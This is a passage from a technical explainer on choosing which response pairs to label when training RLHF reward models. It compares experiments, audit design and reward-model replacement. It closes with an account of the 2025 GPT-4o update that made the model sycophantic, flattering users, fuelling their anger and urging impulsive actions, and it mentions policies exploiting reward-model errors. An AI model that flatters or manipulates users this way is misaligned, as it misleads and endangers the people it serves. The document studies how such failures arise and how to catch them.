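| Random responses from the current policy | Common errors, in proportion to how often they occur | Most rare errors |
| Most uncertain | Responses whose quality the old labels left open | Errors that all ensemble members share |
| Most unusual | New topics, languages and formats | Errors in ordinary-looking responses |
| Highest-scoring | Responses that the reward model overrates | Good responses that it underrates |

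Errors in high-scoring responses do the most damage during policy training. Suppose 300 of 10,000 responses share a fault that raises their reward model scores by 2 points, and the other responses' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random sample of 500 responses would contain about 15 faulty ones, while the 500 highest-scoring responses would contain about 170.

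People also need to compare responses that have the fault with responses that don't, because comparing two faulty responses reveals little about the fault. A developer could pair each high-scoring response with an ordinary response to the same prompt, perhaps from the SFT model.

Any ranking rule can fill the batch with near-identical responses. If the policy has started ending its answers with the same question, the 500 top-ranked responses may all include it, although about 40 labels could show whether people like it. Grouping similar responses and taking a few from each group leaves labels available to study other problems.

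### Two experiments with opposite results

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested active learning on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random from about 93,000 and revealed the label of the one it ranked as most informative. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

None of three rankings tested for choosing which pairs to label produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection, on either Reddit posts or news articles. The first favoured pairs with a predicted probability close to 0.5, and the second favoured pairs on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most. The third picked a random ensemble member and favoured whatever that member scored highest.

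Gleave and Irving blamed the uncertainty estimates. They treated a reward model trained on all the labels as the truth and measured how well disagreement within an ensemble predicted error. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42.

By contrast, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing which responses to compare greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a program chose two for comparison. The best method, double Thompson sampling, matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with only about a tenth as many.

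Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes the response it scores highest. It then keeps picking members until one has a different favourite, and the labeller compares the two favourites. (After 30 failed attempts, it uses a random second response.) An alternative called infomax picks the pair for which the members' predicted probabilities vary most. Suppose four members score three responses:

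| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 1.2 |

Two members rank A highest and two rank B highest, so double Thompson sampling compares A with B. Infomax compares A with C because the members disagree more about how much better A is than C. The variance of their probabilities is about 0.055 for that pair and 0.026 for A and B. But all four members rank C last, so labeling A against C would do little to identify the best response. In the experiment, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

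| | Gleave and Irving | Dwaracherla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 417 million parameters, all fine-tuned | Small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano |
| Labeller | People | A reward model built on Gemini Pro |
| Program chooses | One of 16 existing comparisons | Two of 100 new responses |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate of the best of 100 responses |
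| Result | No gain over random | About a tenfold saving |

The shared pretrained model that Gleave and Irving suspected was the cause can't be the whole explanation, because the ten members in the later experiment also shared one. However, a training penalty kept each of those members close to its own random starting point, which preserved some differences between them.

The limited choice of pairs may have mattered more. A hundred responses give 4,950 possible pairs, while Gleave and Irving's program had 16 ready-made ones, and they acknowledged that new pairs might have been more informative. Their highest-score ranking also compared scores across prompts, which is unreliable because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset.

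The measures of success also differed. Random training pairs are well suited to a test on ordinary held-out pairs. Picking the best of 100 responses depends mainly on ranking the top few correctly, and double Thompson sampling collects its labels on those responses.

The simulated labeller in the later experiment was noisy. When it labelled the same pair twice, the labels matched only about 62% of the time. But it was still a reward model, and people's judgements may be harder for another reward model to learn. The policy also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the saving would remain if the policy were being trained.

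### Close calls or clear differences

Later work disagrees about how similar in quality the two responses should be. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour pairs whose order is still unclear. Suppose the reward difference is between 0.5 and 3.5 for one pair and between −0.4 and 0.6 for another. The 0.5-to-3.5 interval is three times as wide, but it leaves no doubt about which response is better. Zhao and Jun therefore try to reduce the largest value of

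uncertainty / |reward difference|

If the uncertainty is half the interval's width and the difference is its midpoint, the ratio is 0.75 for the wide interval and 5 for the narrow one. The methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on real and synthetic preference data, but the theory behind them assumes that no pair is exactly tied. When people are evenly split on a pair, the rule could keep requesting labels for it, so a developer would need to limit the number of labels per pair.

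Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, chose pairs of responses by several methods, and had another language model label the pairs. They then trained a new reward model on each method's dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a policy on each dataset with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

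| Selection | Reward model | Policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Infomax | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the response that one ensemble member scores highest with the response that a randomly drawn member scores lowest. In the example above, it would compare A or B with C. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference, using an optimistic score for one response and a pessimistic score for the other.

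Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, infomax performed about as well as random selection, and double Thompson sampling performed worse. They found that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong answers, which gives a weak training signal. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can recognise bad answers, and the model learns little about that from comparisons between strong ones.

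Active selection reduced labeling less for reward models than for policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two best methods beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset.

Labeling pairs with a large predicted difference can also reveal serious errors in a reward model that may have become unreliable. If the model gives one response a 98% chance of winning and people clearly prefer the other, its prediction was badly wrong. A pair with a predicted probability of 50% can't reveal an error that large. But most labels on confident predictions will probably just confirm them.

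### Simulated labellers and real ones

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier Google work by updating the policy as labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their 9-billion-parameter policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels of the starting policy's responses. By extrapolation, they also predict a thousandfold saving with a million labels.

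Choosing informative pairs explains only part of this saving. The labels were also collected on fresh responses, and a change to the policy's training rule prevented a late collapse in performance. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and evaluated the policies, so the results can't show whether the policies had learned to exploit that model's errors.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes another way to choose comparisons and proves a limit on how much reward the policy loses while learning. Such proofs don't show that people will label the chosen pairs reliably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative questions can be hard for people to answer, as when they must choose between very bad behaviour and irrelevant behaviour.

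Active selection looks less promising in experiments with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection on control tasks. When crowd workers supplied the labels, none of the methods did better with active selection. Gleave and Irving also found no advantage over random selection with human comparisons of summaries. The largest reported savings in labels come from experiments with simulated labellers.

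A developer can test a selection rule before relying on it. For example, the developer could have people label 1,000 pairs chosen by the rule and 1,000 chosen at random, train one reward model on each set plus the old pairs, and compare the two models on a separate random sample.

### Why some labels must stay random

Accuracy on selected pairs doesn't measure overall accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 current pairs. The reward model ranks 50% of the flagged pairs and 75% of the others correctly, so its overall accuracy is 72.5%. A developer who labels only flagged pairs will measure about 50% and may replace a reward model that still works fairly well. Labelling only pairs with large predicted differences could overstate overall accuracy, because those pairs tend to be easier.

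Suppose the developer labels 400 random flagged pairs and 200 random unflagged ones. The developer can then estimate

overall accuracy = 0.1 × accuracy on flagged pairs + 0.9 × accuracy on unflagged pairs

The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 600 pairs drawn at random from the whole set, but the developer gets 400 labels on flagged pairs instead of about 60. The developer still needs the unflagged sample because only those labels can reveal errors the detector missed.

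In a round of 5,000 pairs, a 360-pair random audit takes about 7% of the labels. The developer should keep these pairs out of training until the new reward model passes its tests. The developer should also train on other random pairs, which preserve the coverage guarantee for fresh feedback no matter how the developer selects the rest.

### Adding new pairs to old ones

A reward model trained only on the new pairs may forget what it learned from the old ones. In the toy case, a line fitted to responses between x = 1.5 and x = 2 slopes downwards, so it ranks every pair between 0 and 0.5 in the wrong order. This matters if the next policy starts again from the SFT model, because its early responses will resemble those in the old pairs.

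Pooling old and new pairs can give the new ones too little influence. With 44,000 old pairs and 5,000 new ones, the new pairs make up 10% of the training loss. Counting each new pair four times raises their share to 31% but makes overfitting to them more likely.

Melikidze and colleagues trained on each new batch together with all earlier ones, while Dwaracherla and colleagues kept only the latest 3,200 pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared two schedules. In the first, they retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 labels, using all the data so far. In the second, they made small updates after every 64 labels. They note that more frequent retraining improves results but soon requires too much computing. A developer who collects labels only every few weeks has less reason to avoid retraining from scratch.

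Labels from different rounds may also mean different things. If 73% of the old labellers preferred a response and 88% of the new ones do, the new labellers may just be more consistent. Liu and colleagues use a multiplier to represent labellers' consistency, and a developer could estimate it separately for each round. Doubling the multiplier would explain the change from 73% to 88% without any change in the rewards. It is easier to check whether consistency has changed if both groups have labelled some of the same pairs.

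A multiplier can't correct for new instructions that reverse only some judgements. If 4,000 old pairs favour answering a kind of dangerous request and 1,000 new pairs favour refusing, a reward model trained on all of them learns to predict that people prefer the refusal 20% of the time. The developer needs to relabel or remove the conflicting old pairs.

### Replacing the old reward model

The new reward model's scores may have a different average and spread from the old model's. Afrin and Shihab put separately trained models on a common scale by subtracting one constant from each model's scores and dividing by another. They set these constants using examples kept apart from training and final evaluation.

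Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the new scores for the same responses have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A data filter that keeps responses scoring above 1.5 would keep 77% of them instead of 7%. The threshold would have to rise to 6 to keep the same share as before. The KL penalty would need to be twice as strong to have the same effect relative to the rewards. Monitors that track the reward distribution also need new reference data. Rescaling doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

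To find out which of two reward models is more accurate, a developer needs labels only for the response pairs that the models rank differently. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of 500 random pairs, and people side with the new model on 52 of those. The new model is then more accurate by (52 − 28) / 500, or 4.8 percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

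These 80 labels can't reveal errors that both models make, so the developer still needs the random audit. Held-out pairs from earlier rounds can show whether the new model has become less accurate on that earlier data, and a set of known failures can show whether it still scores those responses too high. The developer should also briefly train a policy against the new model and have people compare its responses with the old policy's, since Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on fixed responses was a poor predictor of PPO results.

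### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cover real prompts and current responses, as fresh feedback should. But users choose which responses to rate, so the ratings aren't a random sample, and a thumbs-up may mean only that an answer was pleasant to read.

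OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback.

A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. If feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by 3w − 1, so training discourages flattery when feedback has a weight of 30% and encourages it at 40%. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

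Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial measured approval partly through the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so it was poorly suited to catching errors in that signal.

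OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.
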